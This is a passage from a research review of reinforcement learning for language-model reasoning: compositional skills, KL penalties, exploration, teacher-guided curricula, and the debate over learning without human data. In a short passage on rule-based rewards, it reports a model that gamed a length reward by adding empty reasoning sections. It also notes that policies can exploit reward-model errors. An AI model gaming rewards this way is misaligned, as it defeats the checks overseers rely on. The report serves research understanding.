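### Can better single steps be enough?

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* gives a simpler explanation of how RL can make long problems solvable, which is that gains on each step multiply, as in the earlier 20-step example. On a five-step problem, raising the success rate per step from 30% to 70% raises the overall rate from 0.24% to 16.8%. The model then seems to have gained a new ability, although it has only become more accurate at familiar steps.

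To test this, the researchers invented four systems of symbols, each with its own operation. One operation adds letters position by position, wrapping from Z to A, so ACZ combined with BBC gives BDB. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 problems that each needed one operation, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before RL, it solved 22.6% at least once in eight attempts after RL. Its average success rate on the problems it newly solved was about 60%. Across the models and systems, a model's accuracy on whole problems correlated strongly with the product of its accuracies on the separate steps (0.69 to 0.96).

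Failing 128 attempts is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a success rate of 0.24% would fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time, but it would succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. The starting model may therefore have been able to solve some of the 22.6%. RL also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

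This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues' finding that practice on single functions doesn't teach composition, but different problems may have limited the models in the two experiments. The models in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* could write up to 8,192 tokens and often got single operations wrong, so fewer errors per step would help them directly. Yuan's model had learned its functions before RL and needed to learn to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

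### Predicting whether RL will work

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that the effect of RL depends on whether the starting model can perform each step in isolation and whether it ever produces a complete solution. If it can do both, RL should mostly make it succeed more often. If it knows the steps but almost never completes a solution, it needs to learn to combine them. If it lacks a step, it may need more supervised training before RL can help.

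Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. *F* moves the first digit to the end, and *G* adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying *F* and then *G* to 58214 gives 82145 and then 12145. Three small models learned the operations through SFT, and some versions also saw 100 or 300 examples that combined them. Each model then received the same RL training on problems with two to four operations. Results after RL are averaged over three runs.

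| Model | Combined examples before RL | Solved in 1 attempt, before → after RL | Solved in 64 attempts, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% → 97.9% | 63.3% → 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 300 | 96.0% → 98.9% | 98.7% → 99.8% |
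| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% → 31.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% → 86.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

All the models in the table performed both operations almost perfectly in isolation. Without examples that combined the operations, the two Qwen models learned nothing from RL, but Gemma did learn. Before RL, Gemma solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, although it solved none of the 150 test problems. Those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning from RL.

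In the middle rows, RL also increased the share of problems solved within 64 attempts, which pure sharpening would leave roughly unchanged. But for Qwen3-1.7B with 300 examples, most of the gain was in single-attempt accuracy. So the same algorithm can affect two versions of one model differently.

Models' accuracy on the separate skills was a poor predictor of how well RL would work on combined problems. Some versions had learned only *F* and then trained on 300 combined examples. They scored at most 1% when asked to perform *G* alone, yet RL raised their single-attempt accuracy on combined problems to between 17% and 40%. Evidently they could perform *G* within a longer solution, even though they almost always failed at it alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing skills separately adds anything to measuring complete solutions.

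### Problems that need a different idea

In most of these experiments, a model could succeed by applying known operations one after another. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested harder kinds of transfer in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 1,000 problems at a time, then tested it on harder versions of the same problems, problems that merged two practised skills, and problems where the practised method no longer worked well.

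Practice on easier problems often helped with somewhat harder ones. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty levels used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. Gains from combining skills were much smaller, mostly around six points or less. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, but replacing one skill with a related one substantially reduced the gain.

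One pairing shows why merging can be difficult. The model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

$$x^5+x^3-x^2-1=(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$$

$$x^4-3x^2-4=(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$$

The answer is *x*² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that compared the real roots of the polynomials would find none in common and wrongly answer that they had no common factor. To succeed, it has to apply the idea of a common divisor to polynomials. RL did not improve performance on this pairing.

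Problems that called for a new method were harder still. In one example, the model practised counting the words that can be made from a few letters by listing cases. In the test, it had to count the words of length *n* that can be made from three letters when each letter is available *n* − 1 times. Listing cases becomes unmanageable here, but only three of the 3ⁿ possible words break the limit, those that use the same letter throughout, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

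On most of these tests, accuracy stayed near zero after RL. The largest gain, ten points, came from using the old method on easy cases. On matrix rank problems, RL raised accuracy by 56 points on the type used in training but lowered it from 70% to 40% on the type that needed a different method. RL made the model rely so heavily on a familiar method that it lost some of its ability to use a better one.

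These results come from a 7-billion-parameter model and small, narrow training sets, so they are weak evidence about current frontier models or broad RL training. But they show that success at chaining operations isn't evidence that a model can find a different approach. Qwen3-4B's failure to learn the absorption rule is similar evidence from a newer model.

### Does a new combination count as a new method?

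The macros in the grammar clearly took the network beyond its starting policy, but they were still within human knowledge. Anyone with the rules can work out in a minute that "bbqjg" contracts to *b*. The combined functions and circuit shortcuts are equally easy to derive.

In general, though, combining known steps can be as much a discovery as finding new ones. Almost all new mathematics does this, since a proof is a series of accepted steps, and a new algorithm likewise uses existing computer instructions. Sun and colleagues cite Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in topology, as an example of mathematicians combining existing techniques.

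The size of the search matters more. With ten steps to choose from, there are 1,000 sequences of three steps, and a computer can try them all. There are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps, so finding a useful one requires good judgement about which to try. The experiments on composition mostly involve a few operations, often with an obvious order, so they are closer to the three-step case.

Shortcuts could make longer searches manageable. In the earlier 20-step example, a success rate of 70% per step gave only 0.08% overall. If macros turned each pair of steps into one choice with the same 70% success rate, the overall rate would be 2.8%. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare macros to the lemmas that mathematicians prove once and reuse, and to the patterns that expert chess players recognise at a glance. If RL can keep building new shortcuts from earlier ones, small combinations could add up to methods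 that would have been very hard to find all at once.

Whether a problem requires combining known steps or having a different idea also depends on which steps a model already has. The word problem in *OMEGA* requires only a familiar technique for someone who often counts everything and subtracts the exceptions. Qwen2.5 had probably been trained on examples of that technique in pre-training, since it is common in textbooks. The model may therefore have failed because it chose the wrong technique, not because it lacked the right one, and hours of training on listing cases would have made the right choice less likely.

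## Which changes to training widen the search, and what do they cost?

RL can miss a better method because a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, because the policy's attempts are too similar, or because every attempt at a hard problem fails. Researchers have proposed remedies for all three problems, and some have also changed what the model sees as it works. Several remedies let models solve more problems, but the largest gains so far have been on puzzles or have come from training that uses a stronger model's solutions.

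### Loosening the tie to the starting policy

The simplest change is to drop the KL penalty. With the penalty, the best policy is always the starting policy reweighted by reward, so the starting policy keeps its influence however long training lasts (*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, 2026). Many RLVR teams now leave the penalty out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* omits it, arguing that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact.

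The experiment by Yue and colleagues described earlier supports leaving the penalty out, since a penalty of 0.001 lowered pass@128 and left pass@1 about the same. They tried only one strength and don't explain the result. Leaving the penalty out is not enough to prevent the loss of variety, though, since *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies that loss in models trained without a penalty.

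In theory, even a penalty as weak as Yue's should preserve variety. As the penalty's strength approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the starting policy with the wrong answers removed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends treating the penalty more as a target for the policy to match than as a deduction from the reward.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.3 on a model with half a billion parameters. It compared them with *replay*, which keeps training the model on correct solutions it found earlier. The table gives the results for the strongest penalty on two tasks. A higher diversity score means more varied solutions.

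| Task | Method | Diversity score | Solved within 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty of 0.3 | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty of 0.3 | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the starting policy already had a diversity score of 0.91, and the penalty preserved that diversity without reducing accuracy. On MathIR, the same penalty seems to have prevented most of the learning. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting policy is therefore useful only if that policy is good.

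Developers can also keep the penalty but move the reference. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a team at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty coefficient of only 0.0001. Even at that strength, the penalty could dominate the training objective as the policy moved away from its reference, and the updates shrank. When test scores stalled or fell, the team replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser. One reset restored the model's coding score after a sharp drop. Over the whole project, single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains can't be attributed to the resets alone, because the team also changed the data, the number of rollouts and the length limit between runs.

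If training reached the optimum before every reset, the policy after *i* rounds would be

$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\,i\,r(y)/b}$$

which is also the optimum for a single round with the original reference and a penalty of *b*/*i*. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether weakening the penalty in this way works as well as resetting the reference. It improved on a fixed penalty but did not match resets. The suggested reason is that a reset keeps the policy close to answers that the reward model scored reliably in the previous round. The experiment used a learned reward model, so the advantage may be smaller when a program checks the answers.

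### More varied attempts

With more rollouts per problem, the policy is more likely to try its rarer options before training suppresses them. A token with a probability of 1% is missing from 16 samples about 85% of the time, but from 512 samples only 0.6% of the time. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, analysed what one update does to the total probability of the correct tokens at a single position. The sampled tokens can only increase that total. The unsampled ones contribute an amount proportional to

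$$S\,(Q^{+}U^{-} - Q^{-}U^{+})$$

where *S* is the sum of the sampled tokens' rewards, each weighted by the token's probability, and *Q*⁺ and *Q*⁻ are the total probabilities of all correct and all incorrect tokens. *U*⁺ and *U*⁻ are the sums of the squared probabilities of the correct and incorrect tokens that the policy did not sample. If the sampled tokens mostly earned rewards, *S* is positive, and a large *U*⁺ means that correct options lose probability just because nobody tried them. Both *U* terms shrink as the number of samples grows.

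The team tested this on a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 training steps. They continued its training on the same hardware with either 16 or 512 rollouts per problem.

| Rollouts per problem | Extra training time | Mathematics score | Code score | Puzzle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0 hours | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 134 hours | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
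| 512 | 123 hours | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 174 hours | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

Part of the advantage came from the hardware. The processors generated answers twice as fast in large batches, so the model trained with 512 rollouts produced 14.1 million answers in 123 hours, while the other produced 10.4 million in 134 hours. After equal training time, the larger groups led by 0.33 percentage points in single-attempt accuracy across more than 10,000 test results. The difference is small but too consistent to be chance. Single-attempt accuracy doesn't measure whether the model could solve new problems, however. On some of the hardest benchmarks neither version improved steadily, and Liu and colleagues suggest even 512 rollouts may be too few there. When Yue and colleagues went from 8 rollouts to 32, pass@k rose slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

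Looser clipping helps rare tokens that the policy samples. *Scaling Up RL* let a token's probability rise by 40% per batch of rollouts, compared with the usual 20%. The probability could then rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in 12 batches instead of 22. In a small test, looser clipping combined with filtering out groups whose answers all earned the same reward improved the AIME 2024 score by up to 5%. Raising the sampling temperature only delayed the loss of entropy.

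Rewarding variety directly has worked less well. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that a bonus for token entropy gave an 8-billion-parameter model results close to those of plain GRPO for up to 256 attempts. A reward for differences between whole answers did slightly better. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) also found that two methods meant to encourage exploration produced less varied answers than plain GRPO.

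A bonus for novelty can also make a policy worse at its task, since unusual answers are often wrong. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) works around this problem by giving the bonus to an exploring policy and then training a separate student from that policy. The bonus lowered the explorer's mathematics scores but not the student's.

Developers can also reward a set of attempts instead of each one separately. If a set of *k* attempts earns a reward whenever at least one succeeds, then a small improvement in a problem's success rate *p* raises the expected reward at a rate of

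$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With *k* = 8, this is about 7.5 for a problem the policy solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on the hard problem, whereas rewarding each attempt separately gives equal weight to the same improvement on either problem.

The drawback is that the best policy for several attempts may not be the best for one. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't tell which one a problem needs. With one attempt, it should always use A, which solves 60%. With two independent attempts, the best policy uses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. It solves 76% of problems within two attempts but only 52% with one. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have seen single-attempt success (pass@1) fall this way in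 practice, which matters because most users get a single answer.

### A first success on hard problems

More varied attempts don't help when a policy fails every time, because a group of failures has no effect on the weights. One response, used in *EXPO* (2026), is to concentrate training on problems the model can almost solve. *EXPO* also adjusts the KL penalty to the model's current ability. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose by 0.46 percentage points with one attempt per problem and by 2.16 points with 32.

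Other methods give the model help. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that replaces some of the model's own rollouts with a stronger model's solutions, and others that give the model part of a correct solution to finish. The paper's own method puts worked examples in the prompt and gradually removes them, so the model still writes every answer it learns from.

Even vague hints can help. In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026), models trained with randomly chosen strategy hints averaged 59.8% on four mathematics benchmarks with one attempt per problem, compared with 55.7% for GRPO with eight rollouts. Choosing the top-ranked hints instead gave only 55.2%, so the hints may have helped mainly by making the model try different approaches.

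### Training with a few borrowed solutions

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, from June 2026, combines a curriculum with a teacher and reports some of the broadest gains at large *k*. The researchers trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, repeating the same three steps three times:

1. They sampled 256 answers to each training problem, three times over, and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed before its first success.
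2. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems, some that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and some that it had not solved in 256. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions.
3. They applied ordinary GRPO to a range of problems hard enough to teach the model something but easy enough to produce some rewards.

The curriculum raised average pass@256 across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500 by 9.8 percentage points compared with the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The curriculum beat the starting model in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in the other. With Qwen3-8B, however, ordinary RLVR solved slightly more problems than the curriculum on two benchmarks.

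The researchers also counted individual problems. The starting models failed on 538 in total, and the trained models solved 226 of these. Since 350 problems remained unsolved after training, the trained models must have failed on 38 that the starting models could solve. The ratio of gains to losses is far better than Wu and colleagues found for ordinary RL. These counts don't fully agree with the percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, but the count is 86.

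The gains thus persist at 256 attempts, but nobody knows whether they would at several thousand. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. In Wu and colleagues' tests, an older 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved nearly all of them, though with 8,192 attempts. A tight limit on answer length could explain such low scores. If so, some of the gain may come from models learning to finish within the limit.

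The teacher brought in outside knowledge, since it solved problems that the model had failed. But the model did more than memorise those solutions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the first round included teacher solutions to only 15 unsolved problems, yet the number of unsolved training problems then fell by 72, from 113 to 41. The teacher's prompt also asked it to check its work and explore an alternative method, so its solutions may have taught the model such habits, as Claude's did for Llama in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment. The researchers don't name the teacher or report a run that used its solutions without RL, so we can't tell how much the solutions and RL each contributed.

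### Showing the model the current position

Yuan and Xie change the model's input instead, because they attribute the limits of RL to the growing record of past steps that language models work from. They replace this record with a *Markov state*, which contains everything about the past that matters for future decisions. In chess, for example, this is the position, whose turn it is and a few other facts.

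Their theory uses the ratio of how often the best policy reaches a situation to how often the current policy does. The larger this ratio, the more samples training may need. For the whole sequence of choices in the earlier 20-step problem, the ratio is about a million. For a board position it can be much smaller, because many sequences lead to the same position. If the program has to predict the next position itself, its mistakes add an error that, in their bound, grows with the cube of the number of steps rather than exponentially.

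To test the idea, they briefly fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on three kinds of puzzle and then applied GRPO. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Futoshiki is a number puzzle similar to Sudoku. The table shows average single-attempt success after RL.

| What the model sees at each step | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting board and its own past moves | 93.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
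| All past boards and moves, and the current board | 91.1% | 57.4% | 44.4% |
| The current board only | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Showing the model the current board accounted for most of the improvement, and removing the history helped further. RL also increased coverage when the model saw only the current board, raising the share of Sokoban puzzles solved within 128 attempts from 28% to 81%. The share fell from 22% to 4% when the model saw only past moves. But the new input did not always prevent narrowing. RL reduced the share of Sudoku puzzles that a smaller model solved within 128 attempts from 99% to 94%.

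The comparison puts the model that sees only its moves at a disadvantage, because Yuan and Xie did not let any of the models reason in writing. When allowed to, the model often worked out future boards for itself, which would have given it much of the same information. The real puzzle environment updated the board during training, while a separate network predicted the updates during testing. Yuan and Xie tested only puzzles, but they suggest that the current code could play the board's role in programming, as could the results proved so far in mathematics.

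Poor feedback was also part of the problem. Another experiment replaced the single reward at the end with exact feedback on every move. The model that saw only past moves then reached 54.8% on Futoshiki, not far behind the 64.8% of the model that saw the board.

### Reasons to stay close to the start

The usual argument for the KL penalty is that rewards have flaws. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy that maximises the score from a learned reward model may exploit the model's errors. The penalty limits the opportunities to do so by keeping the policy's answers close to the starting policy's.

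Rule-based rewards can have flaws too. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model learning to answer questions about space sometimes left its reasoning section empty and gave only an answer. The researchers added a reward for length, and the model then increased its reward by adding more empty sections. They propose better rewards as a solution and don't claim that a stronger KL penalty would have prevented the problem. However, they found that training collapsed easily without the KL penalty, and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent the collapse.

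Training may not need a tie to the starting policy to stay stable. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained networks from scratch with GRPO and penalised them for moving away from the policy that had produced the latest rollouts. Without this penalty, errors increased during training when rewards were sparse. Keeping the policy close to a recent version of itself can thus provide some of the stability without holding it near human data.

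A policy that moves far from its start may also lose abilities. Baker and colleagues' Minecraft policy forgot how to craft tools when they removed the penalty. *Reasoning Portability* (2026) trained models that handle both images and text on one task after another. With a weak penalty or none, the models lost variety and sometimes could not learn the next task at all. Early narrowing can therefore prevent later learning, which is a reason to keep a penalty even if discovery is the only goal.

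Readability is another concern, because reasoning that is hard to read is harder to check for mistakes and exploits. R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured how predictable a trained model's text was to a frozen copy of its starting policy. A penalty of 0.001 preserved accuracy but did not make the text more predictable than plain GRPO did. A penalty of 0.1 produced the most predictable text of all the methods tested, but accuracy fell by more than five percentage points. In the paper's own method, the two models write answers together and share the reward, which rewards the stronger one for staying understandable to the weaker one. Text that a weaker model can predict isn't necessarily easy for people to follow, however.

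### Comparisons at equal cost

A change to training may improve results simply because it uses more computation, and only some of these experiments rule that out. Liu and colleagues matched training time on the same hardware. The comparison between replay and KL penalties used equal numbers of updates and new rollouts, although the KL penalty also requires running the reference model. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), which trains a model to switch between strategies, compares its method with plain GRPO at the same total number of rollouts, about 22 per training problem.

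Even when two methods get the same sampling budget, which one is better can depend on the size of that budget. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) compared ways to divide a fixed budget among rollouts per problem, problems per batch and training updates. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget and then levelled off, so a method that uses many rollouts per problem may look wasteful in a short run but be the better choice in a long one.

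The curriculum with teacher solutions had no such control. In every round, sorting the problems took 768 answers per problem before any RL began. With the same number of answers, ordinary GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem could have made 48 passes through the training set.

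## Would language models discover more if they started with less human data?

The changes to training described so far keep a model's pre-training on human text. Some researchers think human data is the obstacle, and David Silver, who helped build AlphaGo, has founded a company that aims to do without it. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, replies that training has to start from something better than random behaviour, and that human text is a practical way to provide it. Experiments have tested part of the question by removing human demonstrations and human-written problems.

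### The argument for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating humans can make a system competent at many tasks but probably can't make it superhuman at the most important ones. They think developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. Human data also doesn't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has thought of yet.

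Silver and Sutton see the reward as a second limit. Developers often reward a language model when a person likes its answer, before anyone has tried it. For example, an expert might approve a cake recipe after only reading it. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which depend on what happens when the answer is used, such as whether people who eat the cake find it tasty.

Rewarding success and rewarding expert approval can favour different methods. Suppose a familiar method works 60% of the time and experts approve of it 80% of the time, while an odd-looking method works 90% of the time but experts approve of it only 20% of the time. RL on expert approval will make the familiar method more common, even if the policy starts out trying both equally often. In *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, Kahn (2026) points out that human judges might have marked down AlphaGo's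 move 37 because it looked like a mistake.

Silver and Sutton also worry that models inherit ways of thinking from human data. A model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appealing to spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by making predictions and checking them against the world. They argue that without such checks, a model becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

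Little of Silver and Sutton's argument requires a system to start without human data. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language that software can check. It started with about 100,000 human proofs, and its RL algorithm then generated about 100 million more, so the human proofs were only about 0.1% of the total. Silver and Sutton also suggest that a little human data could support a lot of learning from experience. They argue that experience should become the main source of improvement, which is a weaker claim than that a model would discover more if it started without human data.

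### A model trained among believers in a flat Earth

Silver has illustrated the argument with a hypothetical language model trained on the writing of people who all believe the Earth is flat. The model would learn this belief, and RL would reinforce it if the same people judged its answers. The model would need some contact with the world to discover the mistake.

Shadows could provide that contact. Suppose the sun is directly overhead in one town and 7.2° from vertical in another town 800 km to the north. This fits a round Earth with a circumference of 40,000 km, since 800 km is a fiftieth of the way around and 7.2° is a fiftieth of a circle. It also fits a flat Earth with a small sun about 6,300 km up, so these two measurements can't settle the question. In a third town, 5,600 km north of the first, the angle would be about 50° if the Earth is round and about 41° if it is flat. A model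 rewarded for predicting that third angle would do better by treating the Earth as round, whatever its trainers believed.

The model wouldn't always need to measure the third angle itself. If travellers had written it down without seeing what it implied, the model could in principle find the contradiction in its training text. People often record facts that conflict with their theories.

A model pre-trained on flat-Earth writing could still learn that the Earth is round through RL with a grounded reward, without forgetting what it had read, as long as it tried the round-Earth calculation often enough to earn the reward. Human data can therefore slow discovery by making the model very unlikely to try the right idea, even when the reward is sound. But the example mostly shows the danger of taking both the starting beliefs and the rewards from the same people.

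The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarises a similar argument from Sutton, that a language model trained on data from 1900 could not have come up with relativity. This example is less convincing, because Einstein did no experiments for his 1905 theory and relied mostly on physics that others had already published. A model trained on text from 1900 would have had much of the same material. It might well have failed to come up with the theory, but lack of contact with the world would not have been the main reason.

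### What Ineffable Intelligence has said and done

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, takes a stronger position than his paper with Sutton. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes the company's approach in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as based on RL with no pre-training and no human data. Kahn cites a person familiar with Silver's thinking who says the company wants to build a system that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge".

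Ineffable Intelligence was ten months old in September 2026. It had raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Three of the six people who later joined as cofounders had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft program that depended heavily on recordings of human games. In June, the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* (Constantin, 2026) notes that it had no product. Neither Kahn nor Constantin reports experimental results, so their articles provide no evidence about whether the approach works.

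Constantin describes the plan as training agents inside simulated worlds. That would remove human text, but people would still have to build the simulator and choose the rewards. This is harmless in Go, because a program that follows the rules reproduces the game exactly. But a simulated physical world is only as accurate as the physics its designers put into it, so an agent in a simulator with a flat Earth would learn that the Earth is flat.

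Sutton puts more weight on this problem. He has cofounded a separate company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They base their work on the "big world hypothesis". Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises this as the view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. A system's approximations will therefore always be incomplete, and it has to keep correcting them as it acts.

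Silver's interest is also partly scientific. In a Heidelberg talk reported by Physics World, he argued that giving a system human knowledge leaves open AI's deepest question, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". A program that starts without human knowledge could help answer that question even if it performs worse than one that starts with it. DreamerV3, for example, showed that a program can find diamonds in Minecraft without demonstrations, though it rarely found them.

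### Why a language model may need a human start

Sutton told Patel in a September 2025 interview that animals don't learn from examples of the right behaviour, so an intelligent machine shouldn't need them either. Karpathy replied in *Animals vs Ghosts* that a newborn zebra can run within minutes, which is too soon to have learned it by trial and error. Evolution has already set up much of its brain. Developers can't rerun evolution, but they can pre-train a network on a huge number of internet documents. Karpathy calls this "our crappy evolution", and it gives the network a starting point for RL.

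A language model needs some human data to start with because a network with random weights would almost never write a correct answer for RL to reinforce. A developer could begin with one-token answers and slowly make them longer, but a network that chose from 50,000 tokens at random would answer a question with "Paris" only about once in 3,125 groups of 16 attempts. The network would also have to learn what the questions meant from rewards of 0 or 1, which provide at most one bit of information per attempt.

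Human text also contains information that a model could not learn by practicing without people. The word "dog" refers to dogs only by convention among English speakers, like the human conventions that DORA never learned in Diplomacy. Agents that invented their own language might communicate well with one another but be useless to anyone else. They could learn English by talking to people, but those conversations would be human data too.

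Karpathy's comparison with evolution is a good argument for starting with *some* prior knowledge, but it doesn't show that human text is the best source. Evolution kept the brains of zebras that survived, so its results had already been tested in the world. Pre-training reproduces whatever people wrote, including mistakes they repeat because everyone else does.

Karpathy doesn't expect imitation to be enough. In passages from his interview with Patel that Simon Willison quotes, he describes language models as "ghosts" that imitate what people have put online, and says developers should make them more like animals over time. In his post, he expects RL to follow pre-training. He also criticizes current RL, complaining in the Patel interview that when a model reaches the right answer after several wrong turns, training reinforces the wrong turns as well. Patel likewise regards imitation and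 RL as complementary. Their disagreement with Sutton is therefore mostly about whether starting with human data is a useful stage or a mistake.

### R1-Zero kept pre-training but skipped demonstrations

DeepSeek tested a position between the two with R1-Zero. The team skipped SFT because human reasoning patterns might limit what RL could find. It prompted the model to reason and then answer, without specifying how to reason, and based the reward only on the final answer and the format. In the version of the paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, taking the most common of several answers raised R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

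Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's work as a success for self-generated data. The work shows that a model doesn't need demonstrations chosen to teach it long reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model learned to reason without human help, because its base model had already read an enormous amount of human mathematics. Base models also reflect on their answers to some extent before any RL, and DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in its pre-training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The same approach brought no meaningful improvement on AIME when the team tried it with smaller base models, which suggests that a strong base model mattered a great deal.

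R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. It was also weak at tasks such as writing. To fix this, DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | IF-Eval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 50.0% | 46.6% |
| R1 after SFT on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% |
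| After RL that also rewarded using one language | 74.0% | 63.5% | 72.0% |
| After SFT on a much larger set | 78.1% | 64.6% | 78.1% |
| After a final round of RL (finished R1) | 79.8% | 65.9% | 83.3% |

R1's first examples came from R1-Zero's reasoning rather than ordinary human solutions. DeepSeek took correct answers from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some of them in a more readable, conversational style, and used a language model to rewrite more in the same way.

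The finished R1 beat R1-Zero on all three tests in the table, so returning to demonstrations did no obvious lasting damage on those tests. R1-Zero kept a small lead on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that isn't in the table. But R1 also had more data and more rounds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the demonstrations. The tests also use problems with known answers, so the scores don't show which model would be better at finding something new.

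Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought. DeepSeek found that rewarding the model for using one language slightly lowered its performance, which fits their view. But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, both human languages that the base model had learned in pre-training, so the mixing is weak evidence that R1-Zero had found its own way of thinking. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that systems that abandon human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

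### Models that set their own problems

R1-Zero still trained on problems with reference answers that people had collected. *Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, removed these problems too. One language model acts as both a proposer, which writes short programming exercises, and a solver, which attempts them. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code and checks the answers.

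The proposer earns a reward of

$$1 - s \quad \text{if } s > 0, \qquad 0 \quad \text{if } s = 0$$

where *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. If the solver succeeds once in eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.875. If the solver always succeeds or always fails, the proposer gets nothing. The exercises should therefore get harder as the solver improves, much as an opponent does in self-play. The rule has the same weakness as GRPO, however, because the proposer earns nothing for an exercise just beyond the solver's reach.

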